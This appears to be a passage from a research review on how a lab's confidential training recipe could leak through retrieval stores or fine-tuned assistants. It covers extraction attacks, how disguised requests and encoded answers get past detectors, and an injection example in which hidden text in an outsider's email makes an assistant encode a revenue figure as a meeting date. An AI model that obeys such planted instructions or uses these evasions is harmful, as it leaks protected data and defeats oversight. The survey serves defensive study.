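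Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, which are about a year old. It is less clear how the newest models would fare, because results for the strongest models of late 2026 are hard to find. With 200 queries, the best attack extracted 83.2% of the chunks it could possibly have obtained (not of the whole store) from GPT-5.1 and 88.3% from Gemini 3 Flash. Models that scored higher on an instruction-following test also tended to leak more (correlation 0.58). Qi, Zhang and colleagues had seen the same pattern in 2024. Larger models copied their context more exactly, and training a model to follow instructions made it far more likely to copy at all.

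That trend may not continue, because a model that follows instructions better can also follow the developer's instruction to refuse. Results for individual models are also erratic. The attack that extracted 88.3% with Gemini 3 Flash extracted 6.8% with DeepSeek-V3 on the same emails, while another attack extracted 64.4% with DeepSeek-V3. A lab that tried only one attack on its assistant could easily misjudge how vulnerable it is.

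A research assistant that works as an agent also differs from the systems in these tests. *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an agent first chooses a tool and writes its own search terms, instead of passing the attacker's text straight to the search. This makes the attacker's trigger less reliable. But an agent that opens whole documents puts far more text into its context than the three or ten chunks in these experiments.

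### Defences and what they cost

The warning in the system prompt, the easiest defence to add, reduced what the older attacks extracted to almost nothing on the commercial models, with one exception on Gemini. It barely affected SECRET: the share it extracted on GPT-4o mini fell only from 48.3% to 45.7%.

A detector can screen incoming queries for signs of an attack. Zhang and colleagues used a language model as the detector on a store of financial text with DeepSeek-V3, and it cut one attack's recovery rate from 57.5% to 0.2%. When they disguised the request to copy text as an ordinary task, the same attack recovered 59.6% with the detector still running. Adding a check that blocked answers too similar to the retrieved text reduced this to 26.5%. In a separate study, He and colleagues evaded checks of that kind almost completely by having the model lightly encode its answers.

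Detectors can also flag honest users' prompts. He and colleagues tested one that caught their attack on two of four models but also flagged 96.1% of a collection of complex, harmless prompts, the kind a lab's researchers routinely write. In the benchmark by Qi, Sahu and colleagues, query screening did not stop an attack called IKEA, which asks natural-looking questions instead of requesting copies of documents. It collects the answers, so it obtains paraphrases rather than the original text.

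Another defence discards any document whose embedding is not similar enough to the query's. Qi, Sahu and colleagues measured similarity as the cosine of the angle between the embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Thresholds of 0.5 to 0.7 stopped nearly all extraction but discarded many documents that ordinary questions needed. The SECRET attack was more successful against a similar defence because its triggers resemble real documents. With a threshold strict enough to remove about half of the relevant documents, it still recovered 24.6% of the store in its first 100 queries.

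The lab can also have a second model rewrite retrieved text before the main model sees it. He et al. tested this on GPT-4o mini and asked GPT-5.4 to compare answers to ordinary questions with and without the rewriting. A score of 50% would mean that the rewriting did not make the answers worse.

| Treatment of retrieved text | Share of store copied | Similarity of extracted text to the original | Answers preferred to untreated ones |
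|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 1.000 | 50.0% |
| Rephrased | 36.7% | 0.974 | 37.1% |
| Summarized | 0.0% | 0.911 | 19.6% |

The test counts only near-exact copies, which makes summarizing look like a complete defence. But the extracted summaries stayed close in meaning to the originals, and meaning is what matters for a research secret. A competitor can use the recipe's learning rate and data mix however they are worded. Lyu and colleagues found that summarizing did little to reduce what ALDEN extracted, and in He and colleagues' test it made ordinary answers much worse.

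This trade-off probably arises with any method. Zhang and colleagues found that systems whose answers were more faithful to the retrieved documents also leaked more. An answer that helps one of the ten researchers plan a run has to contain the recipe's actual numbers, and the same answer is a leak if somebody else receives it. These defences examine the text of the question or the answer, which may be identical in both cases, so they can't tell the cases apart without knowing who is asking.

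### With per-user permissions

If a colleague without clearance runs SECRET against a store with a working filter, the filter keeps the recipe out of the context, so no wording of the instruction can make the model repeat it. The attack still works on every document the colleague is allowed to read, but the percentages above don't show that it would extract any others.

The attack mainly lets a permitted reader copy documents faster. ALDEN needed about 26 seconds per query, so its 250 queries would take less than two hours and could return several hundred chunks. One of the ten researchers could get the same text by opening the documents, but copying it by hand would take longer. The difference matters more if the lab lets people view documents but not download them, because the assistant would then give them a way around that restriction. A daily query limit would slow the copying without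 making any answer worse, but it would do little to protect the recipe, which is only sixty chunks long.

This defence of retrieval depends on the filter checking the permissions of the person asking. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, describe what security engineers call a confused deputy, where somebody without permission gets a more privileged program to act for them. If the assistant searches with its own account, and that account can read every compartment, the filter approves every document for every user. The store is then as open as the ones in the experiments. The paper cites a demonstration in which Microsoft's Copilot exposed content from a supposedly deleted confidential document.

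A shared cache could also leak restricted information, even if the filter works correctly. To save computing, an assistant might keep its answers and reuse them when someone asks a similar question. Suppose one of the ten asks which data mix worked best, and an hour later a colleague without clearance asks much the same thing. The assistant returns the saved answer without searching, so the filter never runs. The lab can prevent this by storing the ACLs of the source documents with each answer and checking them before reuse. An assistant's long-term memory needs the same treatment if several people share it. The extraction experiments described above attack the document store itself, so they don't show how often real assistants leak information this way.

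An attacker who can read the embeddings in the index does not need to query the assistant, because a decoder can turn them back into text. Training the decoder takes only public texts and access to the store's embedding model. A list of 1,024 numbers at four bytes each takes about 4 kilobytes, whereas a 300-word chunk is less than 2 kilobytes of plain text, so an embedding has plenty of room for the details of its chunk. The test that Liu and colleagues cite confirms that much of the wording can be recovered.

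A colleague with only a user account sees just the assistant's answers, so they could not recover text from the embeddings. The risk comes from people and programs with access to the index files, including backups and copies made for debugging. A lab that assumes embeddings reveal nothing and stores them with looser permissions than the documents would expose much of the text.

### Outsiders who can only send a message

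In the experiments described so far, every attacker could question the assistant or read its index. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) describes all existing extraction attacks on document stores as the work of malicious users. An outsider without an account has to rely on prompt injection. A correct access filter does not stop this if the current user is allowed to read the secret.

Bhatt and colleagues use an email assistant to demonstrate the problem. Bob, an outsider, emails Alice and asks her to suggest a day for a meeting. His email also contains an instruction that Alice can't see, for instance in white text on a white background. It tells the assistant to look up the revenue of Project X in millions and propose that number as the day of the month. Alice asks the assistant to draft a reply. The assistant searches her mailbox, finds that the revenue is $7 million, and suggests 7 May. Alice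 sees nothing wrong with the draft and sends it, which reveals the revenue to Bob.

Every permission check in this example succeeds because Alice is allowed to read the revenue figure. Screening Bob's email is unreliable because a manager might send an honest request for the same number. An output filter receives only an ordinary date. Bhatt and colleagues argue that the attack also gets past CaMeL, a defence that fixes the assistant's steps in advance, based on the user's request, so that text retrieved later cannot change them. They use the example to show that the attack is possible and do not report how often it succeeds.

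A day of the month can carry only about five bits of information, because it has at most 31 values. Sending the whole recipe this way would take about 20,000 meeting dates, even with good compression. But some research secrets are very small. Whether a certain method worked at scale is one bit, and a learning rate or the number of training tokens might fit into two or three replies. A longer draft, such as a technical document that Alice and Bob edit together, could hide much more than a date.

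Attackers can hide instructions in images as well as in the text of an email, and the usual text filters do not inspect images. Jica, Verberne and colleagues (2026) used such images in *Walking the Embedding Space* to attack systems that return stored images. One run of 2,500 queries reconstructed up to 566 scanned documents. The attacker saw each result and used it to choose the next image, which recovered up to 5.6 times as many items as attacking without this feedback. An outsider who plants an image and waits for an employee to submit it gets no feedback, so planted images would probably yield much less.

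### Requiring every participant to have permission

Bhatt and colleagues propose to check the permissions of everyone involved in an interaction, including those who will receive the result. In the notation used for the query-time filter, a document *d* may enter the context only if P(*u*, *d*) is "permit" for every participant *u*. Bob may not read the revenue figure, so the assistant can't use it in a reply to him, and the hidden instruction can't make the assistant reveal it even if the instruction is still there. If a document fails the check, an assistant that only drafts messages can ask Alice for explicit consent to use it, but one that sends messages by itself has to leave it out.

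How many documents the assistant can use depends on how much the participants' permissions overlap. In the earlier example with six documents and four researchers, researcher A may read documents 1 to 4. When A writes to B, the assistant can use all four, because B may read them too. If A copies in C, only documents 1 and 2 remain, and if A adds someone outside the lab, probably none remain. The ten researchers who share the recipe lose nothing when they work with each other.

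The same rule restricts fine-tuning more than retrieval. When C joins A and B, retrieval drops documents 3 and 4 and keeps the rest. A model trained on documents 1 to 4 cannot be used at all, so the system must fall back on a public model unless the lab has trained another model that all three may use.

In the meeting example, a strict version of the rule would protect the revenue figure, but it could also stop the assistant from doing what Alice asked. To suggest a day, the assistant has to look at her calendar, which Bob presumably may not read. Asking Alice for consent solves this if the request names the source. She would expect the assistant to need her calendar, but she might well wonder why it asks for a revenue report to arrange a meeting. If she gets such requests all day, she may start approving them without reading. Nobody seems to have measured how many useful answers the rule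 would prevent, or how carefully people would check the requests.

For a research assistant, the harder question is who counts as a participant. When one of the ten asks a question in private, there is only one reader, and the rule changes nothing. But the assistant may also search the public web, which sends text to an outside company. Hidden instructions in a web page could lead the assistant to put part of the recipe into its next search or into the address of a page it opens. To prevent this, the lab would have to treat every outside service as a participant, and the assistant could then make no web requests while the recipe is in its context. This would seriously restrict anyone who wants to compare the recipe with published work. The lab could ease the restriction by having the assistant collect the public papers first, then cutting off its web access before it opens the recipe.

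## Experiments that extract private training data from fine-tuned models

If a lab fine-tunes its assistant on a confidential recipe, no filter stops a colleague without clearance from extracting what the model retained. How much the colleague can extract depends on what the model memorized and how easily a prompt can retrieve it. Researchers have measured both, mostly on small models, using phone numbers and email addresses as substitutes for secrets.

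Training lowers a model's loss, which for each token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose the recipe contains an unusual learning rate. The surrounding text doesn't determine the number, so the model might start by giving it a probability of 0.001, for a loss of 6.9. No general rule predicts it, so the model can lower the loss only by memorizing the number. Once the model gives the number a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.1, and anyone who types the preceding words will probably get the number back.

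Segal, Elovici and Shabtai (2026) point out in *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* that fine-tuning adds to the risk because the datasets are usually small and valuable. An attacker with both the original and fine-tuned models can look for text that fine-tuning made much more probable.

To measure the risk, researchers plant known items, called canaries, in the training data, some once and some many times. They fine-tune a model, prompt it with the text that came before each item, and count how many items it completes correctly. Careful researchers also test a model that never saw the items, because some are easy to guess. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sleeping Secrets*, found that such a model still produced 13 of 100 Enron employee email addresses, probably because work addresses follow a pattern. *Extractable Memorization From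 First Principles* (2026) argues that any extraction result holds only for the attack and the comparison used, so the failure of one attack doesn't show whether another would succeed.

### How many copies it takes

Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, trained LoRA adapters for two small models on Enron emails. The data included 2,000 emails that contained a phone number. Half of these appeared once, and the rest appeared two to five times. They then gave each model the text before the number and took its most probable continuation. The table shows the share of numbers they recovered, by how many times the email appeared in the training data.

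| Model | One copy | Two copies | Three copies | Four copies | Five copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.5% | 37.6% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 44.8% | 60.8% | 87.6% | 90.0% | 94.4% |

An attacker also has to know which of the numbers are right, and the model's confidence is a good guide. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect number, the model gave the correct one the higher probability about 91% of the time.

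Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, needed repeated copies of private data to recover much of it. They mixed 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each present 1 to 50 times, into 75,000 other examples, and trained adapters for four models of 1 to 2 billion parameters. They recovered 46.9% of the items with five copies and 88.1% of those with ten from Gemma 2 2B. They recovered almost nothing from Gemma 3 1B at up to ten copies, but 61.7% at fifty. To check that the frequent items weren't simply easier to recover, they also trained Gemma 2 on the same 50 items at different frequencies. Recovery rose from 0% with one copy to 36% with five and 90% with ten.

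Both studies tested Llama 3.2 1B with five copies of each item, but one recovered 73.6% of the items and the other 16.4%. Al Sahili and colleagues used a much smaller training set, so each item had more influence on the weights. Enron's emails are also public, so the original model may already have seen some of the numbers, and an office number can appear in many emails. The two rates differ too much for a lab to use either as an estimate for its own model.

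Important numbers in a training recipe usually appear more than once. The same learning rate might be in a configuration file, a dozen run logs and a slide, and every pass through the data repeats all the copies. Noor and colleagues made three passes, so a model saw an item with ten copies thirty times. Deleting exact duplicates helps only partly. *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2026) notes, citing earlier work, that near-copies can also cause memorization.

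A lab would also struggle to predict which training items will leak. Membership inference can reliably detect whether a text was in the training data, scoring above 0.96 on several of Noor and colleagues' models. But the same method scored only 0.54, where 0.5 is chance, at predicting which training items their attack would recover.

### Which training choices cause memorization

Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, separate what a model learns from many records from what it stores about one. They split a dataset in half and train one model on each half in the same way. For each token of a text in the first half, they calculate

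advantage = ln *p*<sub>target</sub> − ln *p*<sub>reference</sub>,

where the target model trained on that text and the reference model did not. Both models can learn what a job application usually looks like, so that knowledge cancels out. A particular applicant's phone number does not. If the target gives the recipe's learning rate a probability of 0.6 and the reference gives it 0.02, the advantage is ln 30, or about 3.4.

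The researchers then varied one training choice at a time, using student essays, invented job applications and medical cases. Smaller datasets, higher learning rates and longer training all increased memorization. Memorization kept growing until the models had made about ten times as many passes through the training data as they needed for their best performance on unseen records. Stopping training when that performance peaked removed much of the memorization but not all.

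The effect of model size is less clear. Al Sahili and colleagues extracted 19.8% of a set of original training passages from a 125-million-parameter model and 70.6% from a 6-billion-parameter model. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found no consistent effect of size when fine-tuning stopped at the best point. Nearly all of these models are much smaller than the ones a leading lab would fine-tune.

Facts that no rule predicts are the most exposed to extraction. In one of the *TRAP* experiments, each job applicant had a number calculated from other details in the application. The models learned the calculation when it was simple and memorized almost nothing, but they memorized the numbers when the calculation was too hard to learn.

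In another experiment, 20 of 2,000 applicants had a random favourite number that appeared nowhere in their application. Models trained on all 2,000 examples memorized these numbers far more strongly than models trained on the 20 alone. The other 1,980 examples kept improving average performance, so training continued, and each extra pass reinforced the 20 numbers. A recipe's settings among a lab's ordinary documents are much like these numbers, so a model may already have memorized them by the time average performance peaks and the lab stops training.

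Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' remedy, also called TRAP, adds a penalty to the loss whenever a token's advantage exceeds a threshold. With the 20 favourite numbers, it brought memorization close to the level of an untrained model and barely affected performance. But a lab fine-tunes on the recipe to teach the model the settings. The penalty suppresses them if the recipe is in only one half of the data, and has little effect if it is in both, because the reference model has then learned them too. TRAP is better suited to secrets that enter the training data by accident, such as a password in a log. Segal and colleagues' defence has a similar limitation because it combines two models by taking the smaller of their rescaled probabilities, which favours what both have learned.

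Differentially private training prevented all 9,600 attempted recoveries in Noor and colleagues' main test, but it cut Llama's accuracy on a language-inference task from 79% to 47%. Bhatt and colleagues' objection also still applies, because the privacy guarantee weakens when a secret is spread over many related documents.

### Later fine-tuning that revives old data

A model may still retain private information that it no longer outputs. Li and colleagues trained models to match Enron employees with their email addresses, then trained them further on Wikipedia text, which made the addresses harder to recover. After the Wikipedia training, GPT-2 Medium returned 42 of 100 target addresses.

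The researchers then had the model guess addresses, kept the 50 it assigned the highest probability, and trained a new adapter on them without checking whether they were correct. Recovery rose to 63 of 100. It stayed at 13 when they attached the same adapters to the model that had never been trained on the targets, so the adapters had not just taught the model how Enron addresses look. Across six models, the gain was between 6 and 21 addresses. Recovery still averaged about 57 when the guesses concerned people outside the original data.

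The attack worked much less well when the researchers replaced the addresses with random codes. This suggests that the numbers in a recipe may be somewhat safer than its prose, which follows patterns. The attack also gained almost nothing on models that had undergone training meant to make them forget the targets.

The attacker needs token probabilities and the ability to fine-tune the model. Someone who steals the weights has both, but a colleague who can only type questions normally has neither. The lab could cause a similar effect itself through further training. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training* (2025) found that models could start to reproduce personal details from earlier in training after seeing similar-looking ones later. This accounted for up to a third of the memorization in its experiments. A lab that fine-tunes its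 assistant every month on similar documents would therefore have to repeat its leak tests each time.

### What tests with phone numbers miss

Counting exact matches is a sensible way to measure leaked phone numbers, because a phone number is useless unless every digit is right. But this method can miss a leaked training recipe, which the assistant can reveal in completely different words. For example, if the assistant advises a colleague to halve the share of web text late in training, it may have revealed the most valuable idea in the document without reproducing any of its sentences.

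Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues built a filter that blocked every word-for-word copy of the training data, but slightly reworded prompts still extracted memorized information (*Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, 2022).

How well a model recalls its training data word for word is also a poor guide to what someone can learn by asking it questions. In *Rethinking the Role of Verbatim Memorization in LLM Privacy*, researchers fine-tuned models on invented biographies and then trained them to follow instructions. Better word-for-word memorization did not necessarily lead to more leakage in chat. Models that were better at processing what they knew leaked more easily, even when they were smaller. Current research assistants are very good at processing what they know, so a low score on word-for-word recall should give a lab little reassurance.

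Zhao and colleagues' canaries are closer to research secrets. They invented 100 names of medicines, added each to one fictional patient's record, and put between 1 and 64 copies of that record among 5,000 others. They tested the models by giving them the record up to the missing name and by asking which medicine the patient took. They measured the probability the models assigned to the right name rather than counting how many names they recovered.

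Ordinary fine-tuning produced the most capable models and some of the worst leakage. Removing patients' names and addresses from the training data did not help, because it left in other private details, such as their medicines. It would likewise leave in a lab's learning rates. The best compromise was to have another language model rewrite each record and replace its rare details with invented ones. But a training recipe is valuable for its rare details, so this would remove what the lab wanted the model to learn.

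None of these experiments tests the most natural way for a colleague to get information from a recipe, which is to ask the model for advice on planning a similar run. The answer might draw on the recipe without mentioning it, and neither the colleague nor the lab would necessarily notice.

### Combining retrieval with a fine-tuned model

A lab could fine-tune a model on some documents and have it retrieve others. Early evidence suggested retrieved text would help protect the training data. In *The Good and The Bad*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sent 5,000 prompts to GPT-Neo 1.3B, an older model whose original training data includes the Enron emails. Without retrieval, they extracted 245 email addresses. When the system added Wikipedia passages to each prompt, they extracted 2. When it retrieved from a store of other people's emails instead, they extracted only 4 addresses from the training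 data, but also 20 from the store.

Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy*, tested the same idea in ten-turn conversations with three models of 6 to 12 billion parameters. When the system cleared the conversation after every turn, retrieval reduced the leakage of contact details by 74 to 83%. When it kept the whole conversation, as most assistants do, the reduction was only 26 to 38%. Keeping just one earlier turn raised leakage to about the same level as keeping the full history.

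They also replaced the retrieved passages with random ones of the same length. With the conversation cleared, the random passages achieved 91 to 99.5% of the reduction, so almost any extra text would have worked nearly as well. Zeng and colleagues had found that adding random characters helped much less, but they used only 50 tokens. Retrieval is therefore a weak defence for secrets in the weights, and it offers no protection against someone who steals the model, since they can run it without retrieval.

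### The same recipe in weights and in a store

The table compares a document store that has a working filter with a shared model fine-tuned on the recipe.

| | Document store | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Who can draw on the recipe | The ten named researchers | Everyone who may query the model |
| When the lab can check identity | At every search, for every chunk | When somebody opens the model |
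| What a permitted user can extract | Most or all of the text, nearly word for word | Some of the facts, mixed with errors |
| What a colleague without clearance can extract | Nothing | As much as a permitted user |
| What a thief gets | Every document in full | Whatever the weights retained, with unlimited attempts |

Fine-tuning compares better with retrieval if the lab gives the model, or an adapter, only to the ten people cleared to read the recipe. A colleague without clearance then gets nothing from either system. But the lab still can't hide one paragraph of the recipe from one of the ten, which it could do with retrieval by giving that paragraph its own access-control list.

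A user with access to the recipe can extract far more text from a retrieval store than from a fine-tuned model. The best attack on GPT-5.1 copied 83% of the chunks it could reach. In the fine-tuning experiments, attackers who already knew the words preceding each item recovered between almost none and 45% of the items that appeared once. A colleague would have to guess those words, though a phrase like "peak learning rate:" is easy to guess.

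No published experiment seems to compare stolen weights with a stolen store directly, but the store looks more useful to a thief who wants the documents. A million chunks with their embeddings take up about 6 gigabytes, whereas a model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. The store also contains the failed runs and side notes that a thief would never think to ask a model about, and its access lists show which documents the lab considers most sensitive. Someone who steals the weights has to work out what to ask and which answers are real. The model's confidence helps with this, and so does comparing the model with the original if the thief has it.

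Fine-tuning doesn't remove that target, because the lab will probably keep the original documents for its staff to read. A thief can then take the recipe from either the documents or the model.

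## Experiments comparing retrieval and fine-tuning for facts

A lab also needs to know whether the ten permitted researchers get useful answers, which extraction experiments don't show. The simplest test is to give a model new documents and ask it factual questions about them. In 2023, retrieval did far better on this test than fine-tuning. Researchers have since learned how to prepare documents for training, and small fine-tuned models now match or slightly beat simple retrieval on several tests.

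### The early results

Ovadia and colleagues had GPT-4 write 910 multiple-choice questions about US events from August to November 2023, after the tested models' training data ended. They gave the models the matching Wikipedia articles through retrieval, continual pre-training, or both. In some runs, they also trained the models on ten paraphrases of each passage. Random guessing would score 25%.

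| Model | Nothing added | Retrieval | Training on articles | Training with paraphrases | Paraphrases and retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1% | 87.5% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 83.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3% | 58.5% | 21.9% | 39.2% | 52.0% |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6% | 87.6% | 51.1% | 56.6% | 82.6% |

Training on the articles barely helped two of the models and made Llama 2 worse than guessing. Adding paraphrases of the articles to the training data improved accuracy, which kept rising as the researchers added more. But the test favored retrieval, because GPT-4 wrote each question from a single passage and the search only had to find that passage.

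In *FineTuneBench*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested OpenAI's and Google's commercial fine-tuning services. They trained five models on questions and answers about recent news, invented people, changed medical guidelines and renamed functions in a code library, then asked about the same facts in other ways. The models averaged 37% on new facts and 19% on changed ones, but scores varied widely. On reworded news questions, GPT-4o mini scored 98%, GPT-4o 56%, and the two Gemini models zero.

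Models that could repeat a fact often couldn't use it. GPT-4o learned that an invented person weighed 189 pounds, then answered "No" when asked if that person weighed more than 150. Fine-tuning hardly changed the models' accuracy on such questions, or on questions comparing two people.

The zeros for Gemini probably result more from the service's default settings than from the models. In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro with their own settings, and it learned small sets of facts well.

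### Why training on a document is not enough

Zhao and colleagues first trained Gemini 1.5 Pro on 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sport in 2024. After 40 passes through the articles, it answered only 11% of questions about them correctly. The same kind of training did teach tone of voice, and another model could match 96% of the answers to the correct one of ten tones, such as sarcastic or formal.

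To find out why, they ran nearly 4,000 experiments that varied the kind and number of facts, the form of the training text and the form of the test. They kept only test questions that the original model answered correctly five times out of five when given the information in its context. Wrong answers after fine-tuning therefore meant that training had failed to convey the fact, not that the question was too hard.

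Models learned facts much better from question-and-answer pairs than from articles containing the same facts, even when the test was to fill in a missing part of an article. Numbers were harder to learn than descriptive facts. The models usually got the order of magnitude right but the number wrong, such as 912 donors instead of 578. Accuracy also fell as the number of facts grew from 20 to 4,000, even though the researchers increased the training data in proportion. A training recipe is therefore hard to teach by fine-tuning, since it consists largely of exact numbers scattered through ordinary documents.

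This seems to conflict with the extraction experiments, in which models readily output phone numbers and other unpredictable details. But the attackers in those experiments typed the words that came before the number in the training data, whereas a researcher asks in her own words. A model trained on plain documents may therefore leak a learning rate to someone who guesses the original wording but give a colleague the wrong value.

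Fine-tuning trains a model to predict each word from the words before it, so the model mostly learns a fact in the order the text states it. For example, training on the sentence "Run 41 had a peak learning rate of 0.0003" makes "0.0003" more probable after the words before it, but does little to make "run 41" more probable after "The run with a peak learning rate of 0.0003 was". This failure is called the reversal curse. If the sentence is in the context instead, the model can process all of it together with the question and use the fact in either direction.

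*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compares fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on invented facts with putting the training documents in its context. One set of facts described fictional celebrities, always giving the name before the description. When the test gave the description and asked for the name, the model scored close to 100% with the documents in context and close to zero after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model did worse than guessing because it always chose other names it had learned to produce during training.

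Putting the facts in context also worked much better than fine-tuning for simple logic, such as concluding from "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" that all troff are yomp. The gap was smaller in a richer test with 2,200 short documents about 110 invented categories of animals and objects. The fine-tuned model got some reversals right in that test, perhaps because it could infer the answer from related facts. A lab's documents are probably more like the ones in this test, since many describe the same runs from different angles.

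### Rewriting documents for training

If a document states a fact in only one direction and one wording, the lab can have a model write the reverse and other wordings before training. Lampinen and colleagues had a model rephrase and reverse each sentence, and draw conclusions by linking each document to the rest. Fine-tuning on the original and added text did far better than fine-tuning on the original alone, and often better than putting the documents in the context. With this method, the model does the reasoning once, before training, rather than for every question.

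In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well a model learns facts from many rewrites of the same text. They used seven fixed prompts to generate material such as key concepts, implications, case studies and a discussion between two readers. From 200 Wikipedia passages, they produced about 120 million tokens, 4,000 times the original amount. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on this text answered 91.27% of questions correctly without seeing the passages. The original model scored 91.38% when given the passages and 31.31% without them.

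Most of the gain came from the first rewrites. Five rewrites per passage, the number used in earlier work, gave 58.2%, and 27 gave 70.7%. The seven prompts reached 87.7% with 22 million tokens, less than a fifth of the full amount. The rewrites also have to differ from one another. A method that used reinforcement learning to train the rewriting model stopped improving at about 74%, apparently because its output became repetitive.

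*Synthetic Mixed Training* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared training on synthetic text with retrieval. When models were trained only on rewritten documents, or only on synthetic questions with explained answers, performance levelled off below retrieval. With an equal mix of the two, it kept improving and eventually overtook retrieval. Synthetic questions about medical records also helped a model learn short stories, which suggests that the questions partly teach a model how to recall what it has read. Labelling each piece of training text with its source, such as a story's title or a company's name, helped too. A lab would do this by naming the run or project in every rewrite.

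The table gives their results for two models with 8 billion parameters.

| Test | Model | Retrieval only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short stories | Llama | 65.3% | 68.2% | 69.7% |
| Short stories | Qwen | 69.2% | 70.1% | 73.6% |
| Medical records | Llama | 70.0% | 71.2% | 80.3% |
| Medical records | Qwen | 73.7% | 76.7% | 82.3% |
| Company finances | Llama | 48.0% | 52.6% | 54.3% |
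| Company finances | Qwen | 58.8% | 55.5% | 60.2% |

Training alone beat retrieval alone in five of the six rows, but by small margins. The finance test has only 150 questions, so training's 4.6-point lead with Llama amounts to about seven questions. The retrieval system searched only once per question, and Suresh and colleagues' results suggest that searching repeatedly would do considerably better. Fine-tuning now performs about as well as simple retrieval, but these results don't establish that it beats the kind of retrieval a lab would use today.

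Larger models needed less rewritten text to match retrieval. Han and colleagues estimated that a model with 1.7 billion parameters needed 813 times the original amount of text, and one with 14 billion needed 102 times. If the trend continues, a leading AI lab's model would need even less, but nobody trained one in these experiments.

### Self-distillation

Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues (2024) use a more efficient method in *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation*. A model reads a document and writes questions and answers about it. Two copies of the model then process each question and answer, but only one, the teacher, also has the document in its context. At every token of the answer, the teacher calculates a probability for each possible next token. Training adjusts the other copy, the student, to give the same probabilities without the document.

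Ordinary fine-tuning treats one written answer as correct and every alternative as wrong. The teacher's probabilities also tell the student which other answers would have been acceptable, and they change little where the document adds nothing. (A lab that trains on its assistant's sessions could transfer retrieved secrets into the weights in a similar way without intending to.)

Kujanpää and colleagues tested this on about 200 documents from each of four sources. Llama 3 8B scored as follows.

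| Source | Ordinary fine-tuning on questions | Self-distillation | Retrieval | Self-distillation and retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 75.9% | 86.1% | 86.3% | 88.5% |
| Wikipedia | 89.5% | 94.4% | 95.6% | 96.7% |
| New York Times | 87.5% | 93.6% | 96.3% | 96.9% |
| Reddit posts | 69.8% | 79.5% | 78.6% | 77.8% |

Both kinds of training damaged the model's general abilities. Its average score on difficult exam questions in six subjects fell from 38.3% to 34.0% after self-distillation and to 31.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. Mixing in general instructions, and training the student to answer them as before, brought the self-distilled model's average back up to 37.2%.

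The method also needed large adapters. Kujanpää and colleagues used rank 1,024 for this model, and smaller adapters learned less. At rank 1,024, an adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 grid holds half as many numbers as the grid, compared with less than 1% at rank 16. A lab that wants a separate adapter for each compartment would have to store and load much bigger files than the usual description of LoRA suggests.

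### Questions that need several facts

Planning a training run requires combining facts. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuned models were poor at combining facts even when their training data included worked examples that used each fact as one step of an argument. Those examples helped with reasoning but made direct recall worse.

A likely explanation is that a direct question names its subject, which helps the model recall the fact, while a planning question may not. Suppose a researcher asks for a learning rate for a new run, and the most useful evidence is that run 41 failed. A fine-tuned model has to recall run 41 even though the question doesn't mention it. Retrieval can miss the run 41 document for the same reason, but the assistant can search again with different words, and once the document is in the context, the model can use it fully.

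*Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) seems to find the opposite. Yang, Song and colleagues wrote over 10,000 questions about events in 2024, each meant to require several facts. Three models with about 7 billion parameters scored 28 to 33% without retrieval or extra training, 32 to 39% after training on the articles, 65 to 75% with retrieval and 81 to 88% after training on questions.

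The last result needs caution because the training and test questions came from the same event descriptions, though a different model wrote the training questions. The trained models also had a special output layer for choosing among four options, while the retrieval models had only three examples of the format. Yang and colleagues warn that training on questions can teach the patterns of a test along with its facts. They also wrote each question from a single 200-token passage, so the questions are a weak test of combining documents.

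Kujanpää and colleagues used a harder test, HotpotQA, in which the facts for each answer come from two paragraphs and the model must write the answer. Self-distillation raised Llama 3 8B from 53.0% to 73.7%, but retrieval reached 79.5%. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 73.4% with self-distillation and 83.5% with retrieval. Each training question covered only one paragraph, so training on questions that link paragraphs might narrow the gap. Using rewritten text alone, Tang and colleagues raised Qwen from 60.9% to 86.6% on questions that span several news articles, but they did not test retrieval on those questions.

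### Using both methods together

In Ovadia and colleagues' experiment, adding fine-tuning to retrieval made all three models worse on new events. They suggest the fine-tuned models had lost some of their other abilities. The newer training methods mostly avoid this. In Han and colleagues' table, combining fine-tuning with retrieval beat retrieval alone in every row, by 5.9 points on average. Self-distillation plus retrieval reached 82.1% on HotpotQA with Llama and 87.0% with the larger Qwen model, both a few points above retrieval alone.

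Llama on Reddit posts was the exception in Kujanpää and colleagues' results. Many of the posts ask for similar advice, so the search often returns the wrong ones and the model confuses them. Training that included irrelevant documents in the context raised accuracy with retrieval from 78.6% to 82.4%. A lab's run logs also look very similar, so this kind of training might suit a research assistant.

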